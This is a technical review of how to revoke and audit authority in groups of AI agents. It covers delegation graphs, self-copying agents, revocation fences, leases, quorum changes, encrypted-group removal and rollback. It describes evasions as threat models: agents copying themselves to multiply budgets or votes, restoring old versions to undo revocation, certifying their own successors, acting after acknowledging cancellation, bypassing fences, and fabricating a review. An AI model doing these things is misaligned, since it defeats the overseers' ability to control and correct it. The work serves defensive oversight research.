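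The last row also shows why software must treat simultaneous withdrawals as a batch. Suppose one server handles the withdrawal of A to C while another handles B to C, both working from the same copy of the graph. The first finds that C survives through B, and the second finds that C survives through A. Each answer is correct by itself, but combining them removes nobody, although both C and D should lose authority. The overseer can avoid this error by updating the graph after the first withdrawal, or by removing both edges at once and computing the difference. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 batches of two to four edges in random graphs, and combining the single-edge answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. Such batches are common in emergencies, for example when someone steals a company's signing key.

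VERA's rule ignores the order of delegations, so in the Monday-to-Wednesday case it would keep D, which Griffiths and Wade's rule removes. The overseer also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If A let C write to a database and B only let C read it, cutting A's edge should leave C able to read but not write.

### When C needs more than one approval

Liu and colleagues provide no calculation for groups in which one surviving path is not enough. The support sets in Zhu and Wang's work on long-running agents fill much of this gap. For each piece of live authority, Zhu and Wang record every minimal combination of roots that could support it. The same method works with delegators in place of roots, so C keeps its authority as long as one of its combinations is still complete.

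The table applies this to three policies. The last one adds a third planner, E, which also delegates to C.

| C's policy | Smallest sufficient combinations | After cutting A to C | After also cutting B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either planner | A alone; B alone | C and D stay | C and D lose authority |
| Both planners | A with B | C and D lose authority | No further change |
| Any two of three planners | A with B; A with E; B with E | C and D stay | C and D lose authority |

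A tree cascade was wrong under the first policy but gives the correct answer when C needs both planners, so no propagation rule is right or wrong until the group has fixed its policy. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) already included threshold subjects, which are groups of key holders of whom a set number must act together.

Requiring approval from both planners makes C harder to misuse, but it also lets either planner stop the other's work. If A is hostile, it could withdraw its approval just to disrupt B. Requiring approval from two of three planners avoids this and still prevents any one planner from authorising C alone, provided the three are separate agents.

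### What the overseer has to remember

Griffiths and Wade noticed that once users could revoke privileges, a database had to record who had granted each privilege as well as who held it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no summary can remove the need to record the grantors.

Suppose the overseer has authorised A, and A has authorised C. In a second group, the overseer has also authorised C directly. If the overseer revokes A, C should lose its authority in the first group but keep it in the second. Before the revocation, however, both groups have identical permissions, and the same agents can reach one another through delegation, so an auditor could not distinguish the groups from a record of current permissions.

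With *N* agents and one permission, Choi and colleagues construct at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) histories that agree on who can reach whom but require different decisions later. That is 64 histories for four agents and about 35 trillion for ten. An exact record needs about one bit per agent without revocation, but its size grows with the square of the number of agents once revocation is allowed.

A hundred agents need only about 10,000 bits for each permission, less than two kilobytes, so any database can hold the whole record. The result matters more when a language model tracks permissions in a summary of past events, because the summary may leave out a grant that is needed later. Choi and colleagues also show that if each optional grant in their construction is as likely to exist as not, a record that keeps half the information will lead to the wrong decision at least 11% of the time on average,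 however much computation the model does.

They then tested four open-weight models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Given an extract of the events capped at 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The sample is small, and nobody could answer correctly from an extract that left out the deciding grant. But in a separate test, models also gave wrong answers from records that contained enough information. Ordinary software that reads the full record of grants should do this calculation, rather than an agent relying on its memory.

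### VERA's tests and what it leaves open

Liu and colleagues ran each of their 25 LangGraph cases 20 times, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In all 320 withdrawals where the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge had another delegator, VERA kept the agent and a tree cascade removed it. Over 1,960 single-edge withdrawals, a tree cascade was correct 35.7% of the time and a single-company cascade 49.0%. The single-company cascade also missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another company.

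VERA gave the right answer in every case, but this was almost guaranteed because Liu and colleagues define the right answer by VERA's own rule. The tests are more informative about how often the cruder rules fail and whether the software signs and checks its records properly. The software rejected all 760 attempts to use an unauthorised signature or leave out a delegation. The repeated runs show that it is stable but add no new patterns of delegation, so the evidence about how groups delegate comes from 25 cases.

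Liu and colleagues also generated large graphs in which a few agents have many connections. On average, a tree cascade wrongly removed between 5.9 agents (in graphs of 100 agents with two links for each new agent) and 79.7 (in graphs of 2,000 agents with four). These are stress tests and don't describe typical businesses. For a more realistic sample, they extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of these, 29 contained loops, which VERA can handle only after someone separates each pass around the loop into its own events. In the other 18, a tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of edges. A program's possible routes are only a rough guide to who delegates authority to whom when it runs, but the figure suggests the problem isn't confined to artificial examples.

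Calculating who loses authority took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures took about half a second, but a company has to check them only when it receives a revocation, not each time an agent acts.

The model does not cover how quickly notice of a revocation spreads, and D's owner can apply only the revocations it has heard about. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions an agent could take on revoked authority by multiplying its rate of action by the sum of two times: how long it may rely on a stored permission and how long a notice takes to arrive. An agent that acts twice a second, trusts a stored permission for 60 seconds and receives notices after 5 seconds could take 130 such actions. Work already under way when the edge is removed is a further problem.

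VERA also depends on companies not signing conflicting records. The company that runs C signs a complete list of the delegations C has accepted, so outsiders can detect when someone hides B's delegation to make C look cut off. But a dishonest company could sign one list for the overseer and a different one for D's owner, and VERA has no defence against that.

Revocation without consent is also limited, because only the company that runs the delegating agent can sign the withdrawal of an edge. A cannot block a withdrawal, since it does not hold the signing key, but its company can. Without the company's help, an independent overseer can withdraw only its own edge to A, which ends everything A does in the group. To cut just the edge from A to C, the overseer needs the company's key or an agreement that obliges the company to use it. It also has to make sure that nobody signs a replacement edge.

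### Copies that inherit a budget

Everything so far assumes that each agent stays a single agent, but an agent may write new versions of itself, run several at once or return to an old one. A system that copies the agent's permissions each time will multiply its authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) models this problem by calling each version a generation and keeping its authority in a ledger outside the agent.

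The main example is an agent that may spend 100 units and run one process in production. It produces two new versions of itself, both with harmless changes. A reviewer who compares each version with the original's limits will approve both, since neither has a spending limit above 100 units. But together they can spend 200 units and run two processes, even though no one raised a limit and the reviewer assessed each version correctly on its own.

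Zhu and Wang's solution is to make copies divide the original's authority. When an agent splits, the ledger retires the original and activates the copies in a single step, and the copies' budgets cannot add up to more than the original had left. At every moment,

amount already spent + total that active versions may still spend ≤ original grant.

If A has spent 25 of its 100 units, two copies might receive 50 and 25 of the remaining 75. Retiring A and activating the copies must happen in a single step, because a crash between separate steps could leave the group with no working version if A is retired first, or leave both A and the copies able to spend if the copies are activated first.

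Copying can also multiply an agent's vote. Say C needs a quorum of any two of the three planners A, B and E. If A splits into two copies and each inherits its vote, A can reach the quorum without B or E. An agent that copied itself often enough could outvote a group of any size. A vote doesn't divide as easily as a budget, but the model can count such permissions in whole units and require that the copies together hold no more units than the original did, so one copy of A would get the vote and the other would get none.

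Two copies can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. One might keep the right to read customer records and the other the right to send email outside the company. Together they could leak the records, although no one authorised any agent to do that. Zhu and Wang therefore require a single agent's grant to cover the whole action, including the data, the destination and the purpose. This works only if the fence can detect that an outgoing email contains customer records.

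### Descendants, restored versions and self-approval

Revoking an agent that has copied itself raises the same question as revoking one that has delegated, because its descendants may still be active. Some may be offline at the time and return later with permissions that look valid. In Zhu and Wang's model, every version's record lists all its ancestors. When the overseer revokes a version, it goes on the ledger's permanent list of cuts, and the fence blocks any agent with a cut ancestor, however distant. The overseer doesn't have to find the offline descendants, because the fence will block them when they next try to act. Ordinary retirement doesn't block descendants, because otherwise every upgrade would disable the new version as soon as it replaced the old one.

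Restoring an old version needs similar care. Engineers often return to an earlier version when an update fails. If its authority came back with its code, an agent could spend 100 units, return to yesterday's version and spend them again. An agent could also undo a revocation by restoring a copy made before it. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a restored version as a new generation, even if its code is identical to an earlier one's. It needs a new number and a new approval, and it inherits only what the current version has left. In one test, an agent had spent 90 units of its budget, and its successor could use only the last 10.

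If the overseer restores an agent that was removed by mistake, it can reuse the agent's saved code and memory but not its old authority, so the agent needs a new grant from a source outside its own line of descent.

Finally, an agent may not certify its own successor. Certification checks whether a new version still deserves the old one's authority, for instance whether it has weakened the controls on itself. If an agent could certify its own successor, it could pass its authority to any code it liked. A second signature would not help if the agent also controlled the second signer. The ledger therefore traces the proposer and the certifier back to whoever controls them, and rejects the new version if the same party controls both.

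This rule relies on an accurate register of who controls whom. It would not expose two companies that secretly cooperate, and an independent certifier can still make a mistake.

### Tests and assumptions of the succession model

Zhu and Wang tested their ledger on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It gave the correct result in every case through each of two command interfaces. They also ran their own simplified versions of four other rules on the same cases.

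| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept an agent while its session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose code has changed | 18 |
| Revoke along delegation edges only | 23 |
| Check each new version against a fixed limit | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 |

Checking each version separately scores nearly as well as the full ledger, but its three mistakes include the case where two copies each inherit a full budget. The score depends heavily on which cases Zhu and Wang chose to include, and 24 of them concern changes to a single version. In other tests, they stopped the program at 16 points during a handover, and it always recovered with exactly one active version.

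Zhu and Wang also connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the ledger activated a new version after a restart and refused the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine test used a single edit that they had written themselves, rather than the system's open-ended process of self-improvement. These results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether a capable agent that keeps rewriting itself would find a way around them.

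The proofs rest on ten assumptions. The most demanding is complete mediation, which requires every action that matters to pass through the check. If A can reach a payment service directly, the ledger cannot limit what it spends there. The ledger must also be impossible to rewrite, every new version must have a complete record of its ancestry, and the records must be authentic. The prototype tests authenticity only partly, because it checks which party a caller claims to be but not whether the caller holds that party's key.

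An agent might also copy itself without recording the copy in the ledger. Under complete mediation, the unregistered copy has no authority of its own, so it can act in the group only by posing as the registered agent. Both would then draw on the same budget, which limits the damage, but the overseer could no longer tell which had acted.

Neither the succession model nor VERA works out what happens when an agent with several delegators splits. Zhu and Wang allow each new version only one parent and exclude mergers that combine the authority of two agents. VERA handles an agent with several delegators but not one that splits. If C holds delegations from both A and B and then divides into two copies, the overseer has to decide which copy works for which planner, or whether each works for both with a share of the budget. A later withdrawal by A should affect only what came from A, so the ledger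 would have to divide each delegation separately and track the parts.

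## Formal models of finishing a revocation and keeping shared state intact

A computer can work out in milliseconds that A is no longer allowed to direct C, but that doesn't put the revocation into effect. A may already have sent C a job, C may have passed part of it to D, and the database that D writes to may not have received notice of the revocation. The group also has to keep making decisions with fewer members and decide what to do with everything A wrote.

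### What three accurate observations leave open

In Zhu and Wang's queued-message example, a cancellation receipt, a revoked token and a dead process did not prove that the authority had ended, because each concerns something near the controller and the message had already left.

| Observation | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | The service has agreed to try to stop the task | The work finishes before the attempt succeeds |
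| Process exit | One program has ended | Timers, queued messages and remote jobs carry on |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Services act on a stored approval or a derived token |
| One provider reports no open work | Nothing remains at that provider | A message on its way there starts something new |

Zhu and Wang therefore call the withdrawn authority quiescent when it can no longer cause a new effect anywhere, even if C is busy with B's work.

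### From the cut to the certificate

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each root has a version number called an epoch. Suppose the overseer has given A a separate grant for directing C, so that the overseer can withdraw it without affecting A's other grants. This grant is now at epoch 7.

The protocol starts with a cut, a single step in which a ledger retires epoch 7, moves the counter to 8 and freezes two lists. One contains every service that work under the grant could reach, and the other contains the messages already travelling between those services. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under epoch 7, and A would need a new grant to use epoch 8. But C can still use the authority it already holds, because the ledger cannot change every outside service at the same instant.

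Each service where an action takes effect then installs a fence that refuses requests from epoch 7. Some actions will get through between the cut and the fence. For example, if the ledger makes the cut at noon and the payment service installs its fence four seconds later, the service accepts a payment that arrives two seconds after noon and refuses one that arrives five seconds after. It must sign a receipt for the accepted payment, stating what authority it relied on and the payment's position in its log. Each service orders requests only against its own fence, so nobody has to compare the clocks of different companies.

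Messages in transit must be tracked separately. One provider may send its last message and report that it has nothing left to send, while another reports that nothing has arrived. Both reports are true, and both providers look finished, although a job is still travelling between them. Computer scientists met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to detect whether a computation spread over many machines had ended. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier and require exactly one outcome for each: a service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Counting messages would not work, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

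Some of C's unfinished work may be worth continuing. If B's authority would also have been enough for a job that C took from A, the protocol can *rebind* the job by moving it onto B's current grant. The ledger reruns the authorisation check, confirms that the remaining work has not changed or grown, and swaps the authority in one step. Until then, the job still depends on A's grant, so the fences will block it even though B could have approved it. The protocol cannot rebind a job that needed approval from both planners. If C has handed part of the job to D, the rebind must explicitly cover D's part too.

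Finally, a verifier collects signed reports from all the services and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "not quiescent" if there is a known problem, even if some evidence is missing, as when one service reports an open job and another doesn't answer. If there is no known problem but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate". A verdict of "quiescent" requires every fence to be in place, every message to have an outcome, and every job that relied on A's grant to have ended, moved to other authority or received a receipt.

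### Where the fence has to stand

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly certifies quiescence, but the proof depends on complete mediation. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made complete mediation a basic principle of computer security in 1975, arguing that a system should check every access to every object.

The principle implies that a fence must check authority at the last point where the service can still refuse. If a bank checks C's authority when C submits a payment, then holds the request overnight and pays in the morning without checking again, the check is too early, because C's authority could be revoked overnight. The check and the effect must also form one indivisible step, or a revocation could arrive between them. And the service must consult the current list of retired epochs, not a copy it loaded an hour ago.

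There must also be no path around the fence. A fence inside the software that runs an agent is especially weak, because an agent that can run code may be able to contact the outside service directly. A fence at the service itself works regardless of what the agent does on its own machine.

More monitoring can't confirm that a revocation is finished if an outside service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work. Zhu and Wang compare two cases, one where such a service has nothing pending and one where it holds a request that will take effect tomorrow. Everything the overseer can observe today is the same in both, so a verifier that declares success in the first case will wrongly declare it in the second. The only safe verdict is "indeterminate", however long the overseer waits.

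The hardest assumption to satisfy is probably that the list of services is complete. The certificate covers only listed services, and an agent that can sign up for new ones may create a path that nobody recorded. An overseer who wants certificates therefore has to restrict which services agents can reach.

### Tests with and without a fence

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases and got the expected outcome in all of them. In the most informative cases, a worker scheduled an effect, received a cancellation request, acknowledged it and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

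| Control used | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 0 of 1 |
| Cut and fence, with a process still holding old data | 0 of 1 |

The fence stopped the effect. Differences in timing can't explain this result, because the worker had scheduled the effect before any control became active. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified and then re-sealed with matching checksums.

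The evidence comes from one program on one machine. The "effects" were harmless records, and no outside company's service took part, so the tests don't show that a real payment provider or message queue could supply the reports the protocol needs. They also give little indication of how often a certificate would be available in practice. One provider that stays unreachable can block a certificate forever. Withholding the certificate is right for safety, but an overseer with dozens of providers might rarely get any verdict except "indeterminate".

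### Delivered but not enforced

South recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets companies notify one another of security events almost immediately. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can go wrong after such a notice arrives. An overseer who settles for proof that everyone received the revocation could miss these failures.

They set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways, the checkpoints between agents and their tools. Two receivers received revocation notices, and each passed them to four gateways. Then they blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged the notice and stored it safely, but the notice didn't reach its gateways. Of 225 calls in total, 112 went to those gateways, which let them all through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in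 30 more on a second set of machines.

The proportion, just under half, follows from how the calls were divided between the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. The sender's records looked exactly as they would have if the revocation had worked. Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that no method can tell success from failure using only evidence up to the moment the receiver stores the notice.

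In another test, an existing agent worked on ten tasks, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. After a normal revocation, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. With the faulty connection, they allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed a file or database.

Liu, Yu and Zhang count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every listed gateway has confirmed enforcement, and a separate check of the tools finds no forbidden effect during a set period. In an audit of eight cases, accepting the stored notice as proof of completion gave the wrong answer in seven, and accepting the gateways' confirmations gave the wrong answer in five.

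Zhu and Wang's certificate rules out future effects if their assumptions hold, whereas Liu, Yu and Zhang's verdict rests on observed effects but covers only a fixed period and the calls within it. An overseer could use the verdict to test the certificate, because a forbidden payment during the observation period would show that a fence was missing or broken. Both depend on a correct list of the places where agents can act.

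### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

Under ordinary revocation, D keeps its authority until a notice arrives, so a broken connection between the companies prolongs that authority. If D's credential instead expires unless someone renews it, D loses its authority even when the connection is broken. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced this idea as the "lease" in 1989, for computers that kept copies of shared files.

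The price is that an outage at the renewal service stops everyone, including agents nobody wanted to remove. Suppose a credential lasts for time *L* and agents renew it every *h*. An agent that renews just before its revocation can act for nearly *L* longer. If the service fails just before a renewal is due, agents have *L* − *h* left. So

longest exposure = outage that every agent can survive + renewal interval.

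The table assumes 1,000 agents that each act twice a second.

| Credential lasts | Renewed every | Actions possible after revocation | Outage every agent can survive | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 seconds | 120 | 40 seconds | 50 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 7,200 | 40 minutes | 0.8 |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 172,800 | 16 hours | 0.03 |

More frequent renewal narrows the gap between how long agents can survive an outage and how long a revoked agent can continue. But an overseer who wants agents to survive a 40-minute outage must still accept that a revoked agent could continue for more than 40 minutes. Running the renewal service in several places makes long outages rarer, which allows shorter lifetimes. The service is also worth protecting from attack, since anyone who disables it can halt the whole group. Liu, Yu and Zhang warn that counting only the calls a revoked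 agent gets through can hide the legitimate work lost when renewal fails.

South proposes limiting a credential by number of operations instead of by time, because a fast agent can do a great deal in a minute. A credential that allows 20 operations limits the damage to what the agent can do in 20 operations. The services that accept the credential must share a count, though. If five of them count separately, the agent can perform 20 operations at each.

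*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a lasting identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. The record moves between four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so an overseer can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting the history an auditor will need.

Expiry can replace the revocation notice but not the fence, because a service may have accepted a job before the credential expired, or the agent may have used the credential to obtain another that lasts longer. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the service's clock is trustworthy and the deadline also covers derived work.

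### Shrinking a group that votes

Fences control what agents do outside the group, but removing agents also changes how the group makes its own decisions. Suppose five agents, A to E, each hold a copy of the project record, and an entry becomes binding when a majority stores it. The overseer wants to remove D and E, leaving A, B and C.

If only A and B have heard about the change, they believe the group has three members, so a majority is two. C, D and E still believe it has five, so a majority is three. Even if every agent follows the rules as it understands them, A and B can commit an order to pay a supplier while C, D and E commit an order to cancel the contract. The two majorities share no member, so no agent notices the conflict.

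Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout solved this problem in Raft, a widely used 2014 protocol for keeping copies of a record consistent. Their method, joint consensus, has a stage in which both membership lists apply. The leader, the member that coordinates changes, first adds an entry containing both lists. Any member that receives this entry must then treat a decision as binding only if it has votes from both three of the old five members and two of the new three. Once the entry is binding, the leader adds another containing only the new list.

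No conflict can arise during the change. Before the joint entry is binding, every decision still needs three of the original five, and any two groups of three among them share a member. Once it is binding, at least three of the five hold the joint entry, so at most two can still be following the old list, which is too few to decide anything.

A simpler method is to remove one member at a time, finishing each removal before starting the next. When a group goes from five members to four, the old and new majorities are both three. That makes six votes among five members, so the majorities must overlap. In general, the majorities before and after removing one of *n* members add up to *n* + 1. Going straight from five to three, they add up to only five, so they may not overlap, which is how the conflict arose. Ongaro reported a flaw in the original version of this method in 2015. A newly elected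 leader could cause a conflict by changing the membership too soon, so he required it to commit an entry of its own first.

Both methods allow a group to remove a minority without its consent, since A, B and C have enough votes to remove D and E. They can't remove a majority without its consent, because removing C, D and E takes three of the original five votes and A and B have only two. Raft also assumes that the leader follows the protocol, so a hostile leader could decline to propose its own removal.

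An outside overseer can avoid this dependence by controlling the membership list. In Vertical Paxos, which Leslie Lamport, Dahlia Malkhi and Lidong Zhou proposed in 2009, a separate master decides membership. The overseer could run that master, declare that {A, B} is the new group, and have the fences refuse anything the old group decides later. But C, D and E may have committed an entry that A and B never received. The overseer would have to recover that entry from C, D or E before restarting the group, and would lose it if all three had destroyed their copies.

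A removed member can also disrupt the group by accident. In Raft, a member that stops receiving messages from the leader treats the leader as failed and starts an election. If nobody has told E about its removal, E may start one election after another and keep interrupting the others' work. Raft prevents this by having members ignore requests for votes while they are still receiving messages from the current leader.

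### When members may lie

Majorities are enough if members can only crash or lose contact, but a lying member can vote twice. In a group of five, C could tell A and B that it supports one order and tell D and E that it supports the opposite order, giving each order a majority of three votes.

Let *n* be the number of members, *f* the largest number that may lie, and *q* the votes a decision needs. Any two groups of *q* members share at least 2*q* − *n*. At least one shared member must be honest, so 2*q* − *n* must be greater than *f*. The group must also be able to decide if the liars refuse to vote, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if

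*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

The limit goes back to work by Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease in the early 1980s.

| Members | Votes needed if members only crash | Crashes tolerated | Votes needed if members may lie | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | No number is safe | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Removing D and E would therefore leave {A, B, C} with no protection against even one liar. The overseer would do better to admit replacements first, so that the group never falls below four. If D and E both refuse to vote for a removal, A, B and C cannot reach the four votes they need. The protocol cannot handle two dishonest members out of five, which is another reason to keep the final decision outside the group.

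The arithmetic also treats *f* as known. Five agents running on the same model may all fall for the same malicious document, in which case *f* is five. Using different models and operators makes this less likely, but no formula can show by how much.

### Removal from an encrypted group

A member that has lost its vote may still be able to read the group's messages. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (RFC 9420), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for encrypted group messaging, handles removal by changing the group's keys.

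The members' keys form a tree. In a group of four, A and B might share the left branch, and C and D the right. To remove D, A's software blanks D's key and every key above it, then creates fresh secrets for the left branch and the root. It encrypts the left-branch secret for B, who can derive the root secret from it, and encrypts the root secret for C. A, B and C can now compute the new group key, but D cannot, even by intercepting all the traffic. In a well-filled tree with 1,000 members, this takes about ten encrypted secrets instead of nearly a thousand.

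Every removal needs a proposal and a commit, which puts the proposal into effect and starts a new epoch. An outsider can make the proposal if its key is on a list that the group holds, but only a member other than the one being removed can commit it.

Under the standard, a member that has seen a valid proposal must send a commit before it sends any more ordinary messages, and should include every valid proposal in that commit. But the IETF advises recipients not to reject a commit just because it leaves a proposal out, since messages may arrive late. A group that wanted to keep D could therefore go on committing other changes while the overseer resubmitted its proposal to remove D each time. Members could also change the group's settings to drop the overseer from the list of permitted outsiders, unless the application forbids it.

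An outsider may also be able to add itself to the group with what the standard calls an external commit. That commit can remove only an old copy of the joiner. To remove D, the overseer would have to join with one commit and remove D with another, and joining would make it a member that can read the group's messages. *Including Pending Proposals in External Commits in the Messaging Layer Security protocol* (Mahy, 2026), a draft extension from November, would let a joiner include proposals that are already waiting. An overseer could then join and carry out a pending removal in the same commit, but it would still have to become a member.

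An outside overseer may be better placed at the delivery service, the server that passes messages between members. It can't forge messages or read encrypted ones, but the IETF notes that it could enforce extra rules about who may add or remove members. It could likewise refuse to deliver any commit that omits D's removal, and stop carrying D's messages. D's keys would still work until someone commits the removal, so cutting off D's messages helps only if D has no other channel to the group. A corrupt delivery service could also use these powers to protect D by blocking the commit that removes it.

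Even a completed removal protects only later messages. D keeps whatever it has already decrypted, and each remaining member keeps using the old keys until it processes the commit. MLS also doesn't control access to tools, so D keeps part of its standing if it can no longer read the group's messages but can still write to the group's database.

### Four ways to treat what A wrote

After removing A, the overseer must decide what to do with A's entries in the project record. The obvious method is to restore a copy saved before the trouble began. Suppose someone saved the record on Monday. On Tuesday A wrote that a supplier had passed a security review, and B added some test results. On Wednesday C drew up a shortlist from A's entry, while B wrote a budget from its own results. On Thursday D used the shortlist and the budget to prepare an order, and the company paid a deposit. On Friday the overseer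 discovers that A made up the review.

| Entry | Built on | Restore Monday's copy | Delete only A's entries | Trace what depends on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review (A) | Nothing | Gone | Gone | Withdrawn |
| 2. Test results (B) | Nothing | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Shortlist (C) | 1 | Gone | Kept | Redone |
| 4. Budget (B) | 2 | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| 5. Order (D) | 3 and 4 | Gone | Kept | Redone |

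Restoring the copy destroys two good entries made by B. Deleting only A's entry leaves in place a shortlist and an order based on an invented review. Tracing avoids both errors, but only if the record shows what each entry relied on, and none of the three methods recovers the deposit.

What to do with A's entries and votes depends on why A was removed. If the reason was a budget cut or a change of supplier, the overseer should usually keep A's entries, because they were valid when A wrote them. Decisions in which A voted should usually stand too, because a new membership inherits the old one's decisions and reopening them all would paralyse the group. If an attacker controlled A at the time, the remaining members can vote again on the decisions that needed A's vote.

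The overseer can *quarantine* the entries while it investigates. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for a stored item to influence later decisions. Quarantine removes only activation authority, so auditors can still read the entries but agents cannot act on them. The overseer can easily reverse the quarantine if A turns out to be innocent, but B's work may stall in the meantime if it relies on the entries.

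To *recompute* an entry, someone repeats the work without the bad material. C would draw up a new shortlist from the remaining reviews, and D would prepare a new order. This is harder than rerunning an ordinary program, because a language model may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to A. Someone therefore has to check the new result rather than assume that any change is a correction.

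Effects outside the record may need *compensation*, a new action that offsets an old one, such as asking for the deposit back. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this method for databases in 1987, dividing long transactions into steps and pairing each step with another that would compensate for it. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate task from revocation that needs its own authority, so A's old grant cannot authorize cleaning up after A. Some effects have no compensating action. If A emailed customer records to a stranger, the overseer can warn the customers but cannot recall the email.

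### Tracing what depends on a bad entry

Early AI research produced software for this kind of repair. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when its reasons failed. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stored every minimal set of assumptions that could support a belief. These sets correspond to the minimal combinations of planners that can support C's authority. If an independent auditor had also approved the supplier, C's shortlist could stand without A's review.

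*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts the idea to groups of language-model agents. It divides each agent's knowledge into an evidence log and a graph of beliefs. The log holds observations that nobody can alter, and a consensus protocol keeps it identical for every agent. The beliefs are summaries, plans and conclusions, which can differ in wording from agent to agent. Each belief links to the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it. Agents can hold different beliefs as long as those beliefs would permit compatible actions.

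He and Yu point out that restoring database rows after a failure isn't enough, because the agents still remember the conclusions they drew from those rows. Clearing the agents' memories would also delete facts they need for safe decisions later. He and Yu's rollback instead uses the links between premises and conclusions to remove a failed premise and repair what followed from it. They have only preliminary results from simulations, and they assume that the links are accurate and secure.

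That assumption is hard to meet. An agent may read ten entries before writing one, and nobody can say for certain which of the ten influenced it. If the software linked each new entry to everything the agent had read, most of the record would appear to depend on A within a few rounds. With 5% of the record coming from A, an agent that reads ten random entries has about a 40% chance of reading at least one of A's. Recording only the entries the agent cites would keep the graph small, but it would miss any influence the agent didn't mention or chose to hide. A reasonable compromise is to record both what agents read and what they cite, quarantine the entries that cite A's work, and review the others in order of how much harm they could do.

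The software has to collect this information when an agent writes, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory units that carry their source, version, sensitivity and date from the start, which makes later audit and rollback possible. It also reports that heavier penalties for poorly sourced material can exclude legitimate evidence from sources that nobody has vetted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, extends the requirement from memories to actions. Withdrawing a memory means finding the claims and actions that relied on it, so the links have to cover evidence, tools, memory and changes to the outside world.

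The survey *Always-On Agents* found only 27 works with some form of rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it. The 27 include works that correct a stored fact, unwind a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment, so even fewer address the hardest cases. According to the survey, rollback is rare because most agents don't record which stored item led to which action. Some systems save regular checkpoints, as an operating system does, but don't connect them to the decisions that a bad item affected.

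Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a review of 683 papers on agents that learn from experience. Most of the work covers blocking or containing bad material, and there is little evidence about repairing what was derived from it. They observe that an attacker needs only one path that works, while a repair has to cover every place where the material could become active again. In the supplier example, if C saved the false review in its private notes, the overseer could fully correct the shared record and find the same claim back in it a week later under C's name.

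## What makes an audit of agents trustworthy

Repairing the project record after A's invented supplier review requires knowing who wrote the review and what it led to. An auditor usually has to reconstruct this afterwards from whatever evidence remains, establishing for each step who acted, on whose authority, on what information and with what effect. For example, D placed the order on C's authority, using the shortlist and the budget, and the company paid a deposit as a result.

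### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditing and auditability. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the agents followed the rules and who was responsible if they did not. Auditing is reconstructing what happened and checking it against the rules. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. An overseer can hire an auditor after an incident, but the system must be auditable before the incident happens.

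Auditability has five dimensions, and a system can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log includes a database call but not the query or the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the same email |
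| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible, along the whole chain | D's name is in the log, but C's and A's are missing |
| Evidence integrity | Whether someone could have altered the evidence | Anyone with access can edit the log |

Nian and colleagues measure both whether evidence exists (coverage) and whether it is good enough to use (fidelity). If a log contains all 100 of D's database calls but only two of the five details an auditor needs about each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 40%. One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues don't say what scores are high enough, and they cover only rules that a program can check.

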